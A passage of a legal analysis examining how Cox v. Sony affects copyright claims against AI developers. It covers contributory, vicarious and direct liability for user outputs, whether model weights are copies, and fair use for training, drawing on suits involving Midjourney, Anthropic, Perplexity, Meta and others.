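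Internal messages can prove intent even if customers never see them. Some of StreamCast's most damaging advertisements were only proposals, and Souter said it did not matter whether the company had sent them out. But the content of the messages matters. The Cox employee who wanted to keep a repeat infringer for his monthly payments cared more about revenue than about copyright, and the Supreme Court still found no inducement. StreamCast's executives wanted Napster's users to come and infringe. An AI company's marketer who wrote in an email that fans of a certain film will subscribe if they can make pictures of its hero would be closer to StreamCast's executives than to the Cox employee.

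Adding even an imperfect filter should help a developer, but it would not cancel out an advertisement that invited people to infringe. Removing a filter is harder to judge. If a developer removed one because it was blocking parodies and pictures of ordinary spiders, a court could infer little about its intent. A copyright owner would have a much better case if the developer removed the filter because subscribers were complaining that they could no longer draw Spider-Man, and then announced the change to win them back.

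The least settled question is how a developer's response to notices counts. In the Twitter case, the photographer Michael Grecco alleged that he had sent more than 100 takedown notices. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The case is in the same federal district as the Midjourney suit, so the studios can cite it to argue that their unanswered letters are evidence of encouragement, though it does not bind Judge Kronstadt. Grecco had less success with an earlier complaint against TikTok, partly because he gave too little detail about his notices, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026).

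The distinction in the Twitter case is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. Thomas credited Cox's efforts but did not make them a condition of its defense, and a company that does nothing about infringement has not encouraged it. A developer that answers notices and acts on them would still be safer, because it could win even if the judge followed the Twitter decision.

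## Claims that a developer controls and profits from users' infringement

If a copyright owner can prove that an AI developer knew about users' infringement, but not that it encouraged them, the owner can no longer win a contributory claim. The owner may still be able to prove vicarious liability, which requires that the developer had the right and ability to supervise the infringing users and profited directly from the infringement. Vicarious liability does not require knowledge or intent.

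*Cox* did not change vicarious liability. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Fourth Circuit's ruling that Cox was not vicariously liable, so it neither approved nor rejected that ruling. The ruling binds only federal courts from Maryland to South Carolina, and most of the AI suits are in California and New York. A developer can still cite Justice Thomas's reluctance to expand secondary liability, since he did not limit that remark to contributory liability.

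Vicarious liability does not require knowledge of the infringement, which mattered in a dispute over film software. Rearden owned a program for capturing actors' facial movements, and a Disney contractor used it without permission on *Beauty and the Beast*. The trial judge rejected Rearden's contributory claim because Rearden had too little evidence that Disney knew of the infringement. According to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age*, a jury still found Disney vicariously liable in December 2023 and awarded about $250,000. The judge then threw out the verdict because, in the judge's view, Disney had no practical ability to supervise the contractor. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2025. As Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (2025) explains, Disney could end the contract over copyright infringement,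 and its representatives had attended every relevant session.

### Why Cox did not profit from piracy

In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), Judge Rushing of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit traced the profit requirement through earlier cases. In 1963 the Second Circuit held a department store liable for bootleg records sold by a business operating inside it, because the store took a percentage of every record sale. Later courts did not require a percentage. The operator of a California swap meet took no commission on vendors' sales, but the Ninth Circuit let a record company sue because cheap counterfeit recordings were a "draw" for customers, who paid the operator for admission, parking and snacks. Napster profited similarly, since more pirated music attracted more users and its future revenue depended on increasing their number.

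America Online (AOL) charged subscribers for internet access and online forums, and someone posted infringing material on one of the forums. AOL defeated the copyright owner's vicarious liability claim because the owner had no evidence that anyone had joined AOL for that material or left when AOL blocked it.

Rushing treated Cox like AOL because Cox's subscribers paid the same whether or not they infringed. The trial judge had found that Cox profited from infringement because it kept repeat infringers as customers to keep collecting their monthly fees. Rushing thought this showed only that Cox profited from selling internet access.

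The music companies' best evidence was that the heaviest infringers paid more per month, and that Cox had advertised its speeds by how quickly a customer could download songs. But faster plans also suit people who stream films legally or live in large households, and the companies' own expert did not claim to know why anyone had bought one. The judges did not decide the question of control.

Cox Communications (2024), a brief urging the Supreme Court not to review this ruling, argued that every appeals court to consider such a claim against an online service provider had rejected it for lack of a direct financial benefit. That fairly describes the cases about companies that sell internet access, but Napster, which also ran an online service, lost on this point.

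### Subscriptions, credits and famous characters

A flat AI subscription resembles Cox's monthly fee. Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot, uses it mainly for work emails, and once gets it to write out the lyrics of a song. The developer would have earned the same $20 if she had not asked. To prove a direct profit, the song's publisher would have to show that the ability to get lyrics helped sell subscriptions.

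It may be easier to show that infringement attracts customers to an AI company than to Cox. Most people need an internet connection whether or not they infringe, but a customer choosing among image generators may well pick the one that draws Spider-Man best. The AOL case suggests checking whether subscribers cancel after a developer adds a filter for film characters. If many do, the characters were probably attracting customers. If hardly any do, the developer has a good defense.

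A developer that charges for each picture is closer to the department store, because it earns money every time a customer makes an infringing one. The developer could object that it charges the same for lawful pictures, but the department store also took its percentage on sales of legitimate records. If a monthly fee includes a set number of credits, an infringing picture earns the developer nothing extra unless the customer runs out of credits and buys more.

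In the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted an argument based on pay-per-use pricing. Concord and other music publishers had sued Anthropic, alleging that its Claude models gave users copyrighted lyrics. Anthropic charges other companies to build products on Claude through its API, a connection between their software and the model. The publishers alleged that Anthropic is paid when a user of such a product asks for their lyrics and again when Claude produces them.

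Judge Lee also accepted the weaker allegation that Claude would be less popular and valuable without training text that includes the lyrics. A claim of vicarious liability for users' infringement depends on what the users copy. Someone who subscribes because Claude writes well may have benefited from the lyrics in its training data, but the chance to copy a song did not attract them. The publishers' allegation that "countless users" had asked for lyrics was more relevant.

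Even a flat fee can count as a direct profit when, in words the Fourth Circuit quoted, "the value of the service lies in providing access to infringing material". A model that attracted customers mainly by generating pictures of film heroes would probably meet that description. A general image model might not, but in the Ninth Circuit the copyright owner only has to show that infringement attracts some customers, even if they account for a small part of the company's profits.

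But the owner has to connect the profit to its own works. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that Eminem's publisher lost its vicarious claim against Meta for this reason. The publisher pointed to Meta's advertising and subscription revenue, but the judge thought that money could have come from many other sources. On this reasoning Disney has a much better claim than a little-known illustrator, because few people are likely to have subscribed to get the illustrator's pictures, even though a model may copy them just as closely.

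A developer's own advertising may show the connection. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) describes a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against the companies behind Hailuo AI, an image and video generator marketed as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The companies allegedly used the studios' superheroes in social media advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote the service with pictures of the characters. The judge treated this advertising as inducement and let the studios' contributory claim proceed. In a vicarious claim, the advertising would also be good evidence that the characters were a draw for customers, because a company would probably pay to advertise them only if it expected them to attract customers.

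### What a developer can stop

In the Ninth Circuit, a company controls an infringer only if it has both the legal right to stop or limit the infringement and the practical ability to do so. The developer of a hosted model usually has both. Its terms typically let it close accounts, and it can block prompts and images. Anthropic did not dispute control when it moved to dismiss the publishers' claim. The publishers had alleged that its guardrails already detected requests for their lyrics.

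Midjourney is less willing to concede the point. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that the company said in its answer to the studios' complaint that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. Software can screen that many users' prompts even though staff cannot, and Midjourney allegedly uses software to block some requests for nudity and violence. The *Beauty and the Beast* ruling also hurts Midjourney. Disney unsuccessfully argued in that case that it had no practical ability to supervise its contractor, and it can now cite the ruling against Midjourney in a court that must follow the Ninth Circuit.

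A stronger argument for Midjourney would be that filters make mistakes. A filter can easily catch "Spider-Man" but may miss a request for a teenage acrobat in a red and blue suit who shoots webs. It also can't determine whether the person asking has a license or is making a parody that qualifies as fair use. No court has decided how accurate an AI filter must be for a developer to have the practical ability to stop infringement.

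A filter helps a developer answer a contributory claim by showing that it discouraged infringement, but it also helps the copyright owner prove a vicarious claim by showing that the developer was able to stop infringement. This does not mean that a developer would be safer without a filter, since the owner can point to competitors' filters to prove what was possible. A developer whose filter works well can also answer that it exercised its right to stop infringement, because under *Grokster* a vicarious infringer profits while "declining to exercise a right to stop or limit" the infringement.

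A developer that lets people download its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may forbid infringement in its license. But once the weights are on somebody else's computer, the developer cannot see the prompts or block the pictures, so it has a legal right to stop infringement without the practical ability to do so. If the download is free, the developer's profit from any particular infringement is also hard to identify. A company that hosts the weights and charges for using them may have both the control and the profit, even though it did not create the model.

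Judge Tigar applied similar reasoning when he dismissed the authors' vicarious claim against NVIDIA in May 2026. The authors alleged that NVIDIA's scripts helped its customers download pirated books. According to Loeb & Loeb, Tigar found that they had alleged only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, not that it could stop customers from getting or using the books. He contrasted NVIDIA with a company that runs a central system and can block users' access to it. The authors also hadn't alleged facts showing that access to The Pile attracted customers to NVIDIA. Tigar allowed them to amend the claim, and no ruling on a revised version was found.

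Some developers that *Cox* protects from contributory liability may therefore still face a vicarious claim. For example, a developer might rent its model to a startup whose only product reproduces current bestsellers. The developer can end the startup's access, and if it charges per request, it profits from the copying. No court has ruled on such a case, but the vicarious claim would be strong.

### Vicarious claims since Cox

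The publishers suing Anthropic dropped a vicarious claim that seemed well suited to testing vicarious liability after *Cox*, because Judge Lee had already upheld it. Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), filed less than four weeks after *Cox*, dismissed both the contributory and vicarious claims. AI Musicpreneur reports that the next month the publishers also dropped the vicarious claim from a newer suit against Anthropic, but without prejudice, so they can bring it again.

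According to AI Musicpreneur, the publishers dropped both their contributory and vicarious claims because of *Cox*. The ruling explains why they dropped the contributory claim, but it did not weaken the vicarious one. They may have dropped that one to focus on their claims that Anthropic itself infringed, which do not require proof that any user did.

In June 2026, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a vicarious claim against Meta to proceed (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Strike 3 Holdings, which owns adult films, alleges that Meta's employees downloaded and shared the films over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train AI models. Strike 3 could easily allege control because Meta directs its employees' work. On profit, Lee compared Meta to Napster, reasoning that more and better training data improves a model and so attracts more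 users. She rejected the argument that Meta had also profited by avoiding license fees, because the Ninth Circuit does not count that saving as a direct benefit.

The order confirms that vicarious claims can survive *Cox*, but it is of limited use to a copyright owner complaining about output, because the alleged infringers were the company's own employees, who copied the films to obtain training data. Lee's view of profit is also generous. The swap meet's customers came for the counterfeit recordings, but Meta's users may like a better video model without knowing or caring what trained it.

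The Midjourney suit is a closer test because it concerns customers' pictures. In Disney and Midjourney's *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), the studios say that if Midjourney blames its subscribers for the copying, it is still vicariously and contributorily liable. Midjourney's pending motion does not address the vicarious theory, as the studios pointed out in the opposition that MLex summarized. Even if Judge Kronstadt grants the motion in full, the studios can still try to hold Midjourney liable for its subscribers' infringement by proving control and profit.

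### Can a lost knowledge claim become a vicarious one?

A copyright owner cannot simply relabel a claim that fails under *Cox* as a claim of control and profit. Many of the claims that fail relied on notices, and notifying a developer about infringing pictures does not show that the developer earned anything from them, so the owner needs different evidence.

The copyright owner must first prove that customers actually infringed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' original secondary claims against Anthropic in March 2025 because they had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) notes, though, that she found their allegations of profit sufficient. The developer's logs are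 much better evidence of what customers did with a model than pictures or lyrics that the owner's investigators obtain, which show what the model can do.

With a hosted model, the copyright owner will usually find control easier to prove than profit. It should be able to use the terms of service, the existing filters and the developer's tests of new ones to show what the developer could have blocked. To prove profit, the owner would want billing records if customers pay for each use. If they pay a flat fee, it would need surveys of why they subscribed, figures on sign-ups and cancellations before and after a filter was added, or internal messages about which characters bring in customers. A message in which an employee wrote that subscribers will leave if they can't draw Spider-Man would help far more than the Cox employee's remark about a customer's monthly payments, because it would tie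 the revenue to the infringement.

Film studios suing developers of image generators have the best chance of finding such evidence, since many people plausibly pay to make pictures of famous characters. Newspapers would find it harder, because OpenAI counted very few word-for-word copies of their articles in ChatGPT's logs, which suggests that few people subscribe to read them.

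## Whether the user or the developer makes the infringing output

The *Cox* defense assumes that somebody other than the developer infringed. If the developer makes the infringing copy, the copyright owner can sue it for direct infringement, which does not require intent, and the model's many lawful uses are not a defense. The developer has to show that it was not responsible for the copy, even if the user was, because both can be responsible for the same copy. Quinn Emanuel called developers' direct liability a separate and unsettled question.

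### The volitional conduct cases

Many courts hold a party directly liable only if its own act caused the copy to be made. They call this requirement volitional conduct, a slightly misleading name because the party need not know that it is infringing. *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, a lecture by Clarida (2025), traces the requirement to a California trial court in the 1990s.

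That case was *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology had posted its founder's writings to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, automatically stored and forwarded the posts. The judge held that Netcom had not directly infringed. He wrote that direct liability requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when someone else merely uses a company's system to make a copy. He compared Netcom to the owner of a public photocopier. But he let the contributory claim continue, because Netcom might have known about the posts and failed to remove them.

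In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), the Fourth Circuit applied the same reasoning to a website where users posted photographs of commercial property. The court held that the users had made the copies, even though LoopNet's employees looked at each photograph before it went up. Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026), a blog post, notes that one judge dissented because the majority was giving online businesses more protection than print publishers had.

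The most helpful case for AI developers is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*. The cable company Cablevision offered a video recorder that stored recordings on its own servers instead of in the customer's home. A customer chose a program with a remote control, and Cablevision's equipment recorded it. The Second Circuit held that the customer made the copy, because the customer was "the person who actually presses the button". The court distinguished this from asking an employee to make a copy, because an employee chooses to operate the machine and an automatic system makes no such choice.

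The Supreme Court could have ruled on the volitional-conduct requirement in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), but the majority did not mention it. Aereo kept thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a broadcast, Aereo's system assigned an antenna, saved a copy for that subscriber and streamed it over the internet. The Court held, six to three, that Aereo was publicly performing the programs, even though it did nothing until a subscriber clicked. The majority reasoned that Aereo resembled the early cable systems that Congress had meant to cover.

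Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought volition should have decided the case for Aereo. He distinguished a photocopier from a service such as Netflix. Both respond automatically to the customer, but Netflix chooses the films, and he would have held it directly liable for that reason. Appeals courts have kept the volition requirement since. Copyhype calls it surprising that they seem to have followed the dissent more than the majority.

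### Comparing a model with older machines

| Machine | Who supplies the work | Who starts the copying or showing | Who is directly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service photocopier | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Copy shop with staff | Customer | Employee, at the customer's request | Shop |
| Home video recorder | Broadcaster | Customer | Customer |
| Cablevision's remote recorder | Cablevision, channel by channel | Customer | Customer, for the recording |
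| On-demand film library | Library, title by title | Customer | Library, on Scalia's reasoning |
| Hosted AI model | Developer's model | User | Unsettled |

As with a photocopier, the user performs the last human act before the output is made. The user types a prompt, and the developer's servers run the model without any employee deciding what to draw. McSherry's argument that people copy with all kinds of tools, and that the toolmaker is not responsible, relies on this similarity. An article in the National Law Review also accepts that the end user might be the one engaging in volitional conduct.

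But a photocopier's customer supplies the page to be copied, and a user who types a prompt does not. Disney and Universal say that Midjourney produced a picture of Spider-Man from the prompt "Superhero fight scene" and one of Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* from the single word "Pixar". Neither prompt named the character. If the user is the one who makes the copy, then someone who wanted an anonymous superhero is liable for copying one she did not ask for, even though she did not intend to copy anything. The picture she prompted is a copy because of what the model added to her request.

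The user plays a larger role when she types "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber", another of the studios' prompts. She chooses the character, much as Cablevision's customer chose a program, but she does not supply the character's appearance, which is the part that copyright protects.

A developer can fairly object that its model is not an on-demand library either. Netflix picks each film and stores it whole. An image model generates a new picture from random noise, using patterns it learned from a vast number of images. Its developer may never have considered most of those images individually. The picture of Spider-Man may show him in a pose that no artist has drawn.

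The comparison with a machine that only follows instructions gets weaker as more of the output comes from the model. Cablevision's recorder copied only the program the customer selected. An image model given three words determines the character, costume, setting and composition, which is closer to what the copy shop's employee or a commissioned illustrator does. Under what is probably the best reading of the cases, the developer directly infringes when a vague prompt produces a protected character, and both sides have a serious argument when the user names the character. No appeals court has adopted this reading.

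### The direct claims against Midjourney

In their direct infringement claim against Midjourney, Disney and Universal call the service a "virtual vending machine" and say it reproduces their characters when it generates a picture, displays them publicly, and distributes them by offering downloads. Warner Bros. makes the same three allegations in its complaint, according to Brooklyn Law School.

The studios seem to have drafted the complaint with volition in mind. They allege that Midjourney infringes "through its own affirmative conduct", including by selecting which works its service stores and makes available. That allegation makes Midjourney sound like the on-demand library. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in the Midjourney case, said in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) that a website's operator can meet the volition requirement by selecting material, instigating the copying, or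 exercising control beyond the general running of the site.

Whether the evidence supports the studios may depend on Midjourney's training data. According to PayAuthors, the September protocol requires Midjourney to list every dataset it used and a named person to swear that the list is complete. Evidence that employees chose and labeled a folder of superhero films would help the studios much more than evidence that software collected a few billion pictures from the web without regard to their content.

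Midjourney blames its subscribers for any infringing output. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its Next Steps* summarizes Midjourney's August 2025 answer, in which the company says that its terms forbid users to infringe and that it cannot tell which of them are doing so. Midjourney adds that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses. According to Bloomberg Law, it also says that its tool creates pictures from scratch, using techniques it learned as an artist does. That argument doesn't fit well with blaming subscribers, because a tool that works like an artist is less like a photocopier, which only does what the customer tells it.

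Midjourney's answer to Warner Bros.' complaint listed seven affirmative defenses, including fair use and the DMCA safe harbor. Lack of volitional conduct is not among them, but this probably does not matter, because the studios have to prove that Midjourney caused the copy.

The safe harbor defense also depends on who makes the picture, because it covers a host only for material stored at a user's direction. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law disagreed about whether it covers Midjourney. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer, rejected the comparison with video hosting, saying, "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work."

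The studios' claim over public display may be easier to win than their claim over reproduction. Midjourney's Explore page shows subscribers' pictures to visitors who did not prompt for them, so Midjourney cannot argue that the viewer generated the picture. It can cite *LoopNet* to argue that it only hosts what others created, but LoopNet's users supplied the photographs themselves. Midjourney's position is weakest on promotional material, because a company chooses what to put in its own advertisements. Warner Bros. alleges that Midjourney used Warner's characters in its marketing.

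None of these direct claims depends on the outcome of Midjourney's *Cox* motion, which attacks only the contributory claim.

### Rulings and motions on direct liability for outputs

The clearest ruling so far came on May 22, 2026, in the same studios' suit against MiniMax over Hailuo AI. MiniMax's Singapore affiliate had argued that it did not directly infringe and that *Cox* barred the contributory claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026). Judge Stanley Blumenfeld rejected both arguments. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes his finding that the studios plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement".

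Loeb & Loeb reports that sample pictures the studios' lawyers had generated persuaded the judge that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The studios also alleged that the pictures often contained costumes, backgrounds and accessories that were not in the prompt. That allegation is good evidence that the expression came from the model. But Loeb & Loeb's summary does not mention volitional conduct, so the order may be weak authority on who makes the copy.

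Judge Stein's December 2025 ruling for Ziff Davis is similar. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, reads it as confirming that a copyright owner can state a claim over infringing outputs. Both rulings came before the parties had tested any evidence. According to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026), no US court, not even a trial court, had made a final decision on liability in an AI copyright case by July.

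Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has raised volition more directly than any other developer in these cases. Its software searches the web for pages relevant to a user's question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Perplexity first used the defense against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). In February 2026, it told a New York court that users' queries caused any copying of *New York Times* and *Chicago Tribune* articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* pointed out that courts had not yet considered the theory for a generative search engine. The two newspapers replied in May that Perplexity cannot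 blame users for the output of a system it built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026), filed in August against CNN, combines this defense with *Cox*. Perplexity argues that the user is the copier because nothing happens until the user enters a prompt, and no Perplexity employee does anything afterwards. It then argues that it is not contributorily liable for the user's copying because it did not encourage infringement or tailor its service to it, and not vicariously liable because its revenue does not depend on infringement. If a court accepted these arguments, CNN's only remaining copyright claim would be the one the motion does not challenge, over the articles that Perplexity allegedly keeps in its databases.

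Perplexity can cite Cablevision against the objection that it, not the user, chooses the sources. Cablevision chose which channels to carry, and the Second Circuit thought that choice too remote from the copying to matter. But the court said Cablevision had less control over the programs users could record than over those in its on-demand service, which it picked individually. A search engine that picks the individual articles for each answer looks more like the on-demand service.

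Perplexity also overstates *Cablevision* by saying it decided who was responsible for playback. The Second Circuit held that customers made the recordings, but it did not decide who performed the works when they were played back. It rejected the playback claim because each transmission went to a single household and so was not public, and it cautioned that the person who copies a work is not necessarily the person who performs it. That caution helps the studios in their display claim against Midjourney.

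### Does Cox change the rule about who copies?

Several commentators expect *Cox* to push copyright owners toward direct claims. Copyhype quotes the law professor Guy Rub, who wrote soon after the decision that owners may now rely on direct liability and that courts will have to revisit the volitional conduct doctrine. It also quotes the lawyer Aaron Moss, who thinks the doctrine may shape the next phase of litigation over AI outputs.

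Copyhype goes further and argues that courts should now relax the requirement. Judges developed it when a company that escaped direct liability might still face a contributory claim, and even Scalia wrote that its purpose was to sort claims between direct and secondary liability, "not to excuse defendants from accountability". Because *Cox* has narrowed contributory liability, Copyhype wants courts to ask who was a substantial cause of the copying rather than who triggered it. More than one party could qualify, including a company that designs and runs an automated system. An internet provider that merely carries traffic would still be safe.

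The older cases support this account of the history. The *Netcom* judge let the contributory claim continue because Netcom might have known about the posts and left them up. In *Cablevision*, the Second Circuit said the company's continuing relationship with its customers and its control over the programs seemed more relevant to contributory liability than to direct liability. After *Cox*, neither set of facts would be enough to establish contributory liability.

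The argument is less convincing as a prediction about the law. *Cablevision* binds trial judges in New York, and *Cox* did not mention volition. A developer can also reply that direct liability, which requires neither knowledge nor intent, is harsher than the rule the Supreme Court just rejected, and that using it to fill the gap left by *Cox* would defeat the purpose of that decision. Copyright owners would do better to argue that a model differs from Cablevision's recorder, because a judge can accept that without changing the volition rule.

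### When the user's copying is lawful

If the user makes the copy and that copying is lawful, a claim against the developer for contributory or vicarious infringement fails. In the Betamax case, for example, taping a program to watch later was lawful.

Midjourney relies on the same principle when it says that people may have "legitimate, non-infringing grounds" for making pictures of popular characters. A film student might generate a picture of Darth Vader for a class presentation, and a satirist might put him in a tax office to mock tax policy. Neither is certain to win, but each has a better fair use argument than the customer who sells T-shirts. Because fair use depends on the picture and its purpose, Bloomberg Law expects that studios may have to litigate each alleged infringement separately.

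An unfinished copy can infringe, although a court may excuse it as fair use if the finished work is lawful. Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, was therefore a little too generous to users when he told Bloomberg Law that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". His reason was that users often alter what the model gives them.

The developer probably cannot rely on its customer's fair use defense if a court decides that the developer made the copy. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a copy shop sold students bound excerpts from books and argued that the students' own use was educational. The Sixth Circuit judged the shop by its own commercial use and held it liable. By the same reasoning, Midjourney would have to justify selling the picture of Darth Vader, whatever the film student planned to do with it.

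Who counts as the copier also affects what the evidence proves. Perplexity complains that CNN listed nearly 20,000 works but gave examples of copying for only seven, probably using prompts CNN wrote. If the user is the copier, those examples prove little, because CNN does not infringe its own copyright by asking for its own articles. They are much more useful for a direct claim because they show what the developer's system produces, as the studios' samples did in the MiniMax case.

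### Are the weights themselves a copy?

A copyright owner can avoid the dispute about prompts by arguing that the model already contains a copy of the work. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". If a short prompt reliably makes a model reproduce a poem, the owner can say that the poem is fixed in the weights and that the software that runs the model is the machine. Disney and Universal hint at this argument when they allege that Midjourney "accessed the data" about their works "stored by the Image Service".

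Developers answer that weights are numbers describing patterns across the whole training set, and that nobody can point to the ones that hold a particular picture. This is weaker than it sounds, because a compressed music file does not look like a song either. Their better answer is that the model is far too small to hold all the images. The compression that Stability's former chief executive boasted of works out to 50,000 to 1. A model can memorize some works, especially ones that appear many times in its training data, and retain almost nothing specific about most of the others.

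American judges have disagreed, at an early stage of litigation, about whether a model can itself be an infringing copy or adaptation. In 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Meta's language models were unauthorized adaptations of the plaintiffs' books, calling it nonsensical. The next year Judge Orrick let the artists in *Andersen* argue that Stable Diffusion contains their pictures in mathematical form. The U.S. Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 report on AI training, finding a strong argument that copying a model's weights can infringe if the model has memorized protected expression.

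Foreign courts disagree as well, under different statutes. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty Images' photographs. On July 31, 2026, a Munich court ruled the opposite way on six songs in a suit against the music generator Suno. Conventus Law reports that the court treated memorization in the model as reproduction and separately prohibited Suno's infringing outputs.

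The Copyright Office's approach is the most persuasive because it depends on what someone can extract from the model. It would require proof for each work, so a newspaper could not show that a model contains its whole archive by extracting three articles.

If American courts accept the argument, it will matter most to developers who publish their weights, who look safest under the other theories. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, the developer distributes the novel every time somebody downloads them, even if that person never types a prompt. *Cox* would not help against that claim, and the developer would need a license or a fair use defense.

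## Claims over copying and acquiring works for training

A developer that copies books to train a model makes those copies itself, before any user types a prompt. An author who sues over this copying is therefore alleging direct infringement. *Cox* did not change the law on direct infringement, and the developer's main defense is fair use. Lyons himself wrote in April 2026 that the decision probably would not affect these lawsuits.

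*Cox* has still come up in disputes over copying and acquiring works for training. EFF has argued that the ruling should limit what judges count against a developer when they weigh fair use, but this adds little to EFF's better arguments. Meta has cited the ruling against claims that it helped others infringe while gathering training data. *Cox* is more relevant to those claims, though it may not fit the facts.

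### Fair use and training

Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect of the use on the work's market or value. It helps the defendant if the use is "transformative," meaning that it adds something new and has a different purpose from the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other that training a language model on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative", as quoted in *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supports Anthropic in the music publishers' suit over lyrics. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by thirteen authors, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the use highly transformative. The plaintiffs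 therefore had to "win decisively on the fourth factor", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025), but they had no meaningful evidence of market harm.

The judges disagreed about what counts as market harm. Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought competition from AI-written books could defeat a fair use defense. He wrote that the authors suing Meta might well have won if they had argued this and produced evidence for it (Goodwin, *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models*, 2025). But his remarks were dicta. They were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind other judges.

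Meta's win was narrow. In the *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Chhabria wrote that Meta had won because the authors' lawyers failed to gather evidence on the most important factor, not because training on protected works "actually is fair use". The ruling also does not bind the other authors whom the thirteen authors hoped to represent, because Meta had agreed to let Chhabria rule before he decided whether the case could be a class action. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the thirteen later asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already reached different results.

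ROSS Intelligence used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that this was not fair use. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), so the decision does not settle whether a chatbot developer may train on books.

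The next ruling may come from Judge Lee in the publishers' suit against Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to Anthropic's defense at a daylong hearing on October 21. But on October 30, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. No ruling appears to have followed.

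### Books from pirate sites

Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about whether it matters that a developer took its books from a pirate site. Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use, but he sent to trial the authors' claim over the millions of pirated books Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

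In a remark he did not rely on, Alsup went further and doubted that downloading from pirate sites could ever be fair, even for a transformative purpose. Chhabria judged the downloading by its purpose. He thought calling it piracy "begs the question", because fair use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful.

Authors are pressing this issue in a suit against the model developer MosaicML and its owner, Databricks. According to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026), MosaicML admits downloading Books3, the collection of pirated books that also features in the NVIDIA suit. The plaintiffs want the judge to hold that a transformative purpose does not help a developer that failed to license or lawfully acquire its copies.

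The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) opposes that rule. Chamber of Progress is a technology industry coalition, and many of its partners use or develop generative AI. The brief argues that the rule would make fair use depend on the defendant's good faith, whose relevance the Supreme Court has increasingly doubted. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court repeated a judge's remark that copyright "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved".

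The brief also warns that the rule would endanger open datasets such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit's collection of more than 9.5 petabytes of web data. It cites a study that found developers used Common Crawl for at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023. Nobody could realistically identify and pay every owner of the pages in Common Crawl.

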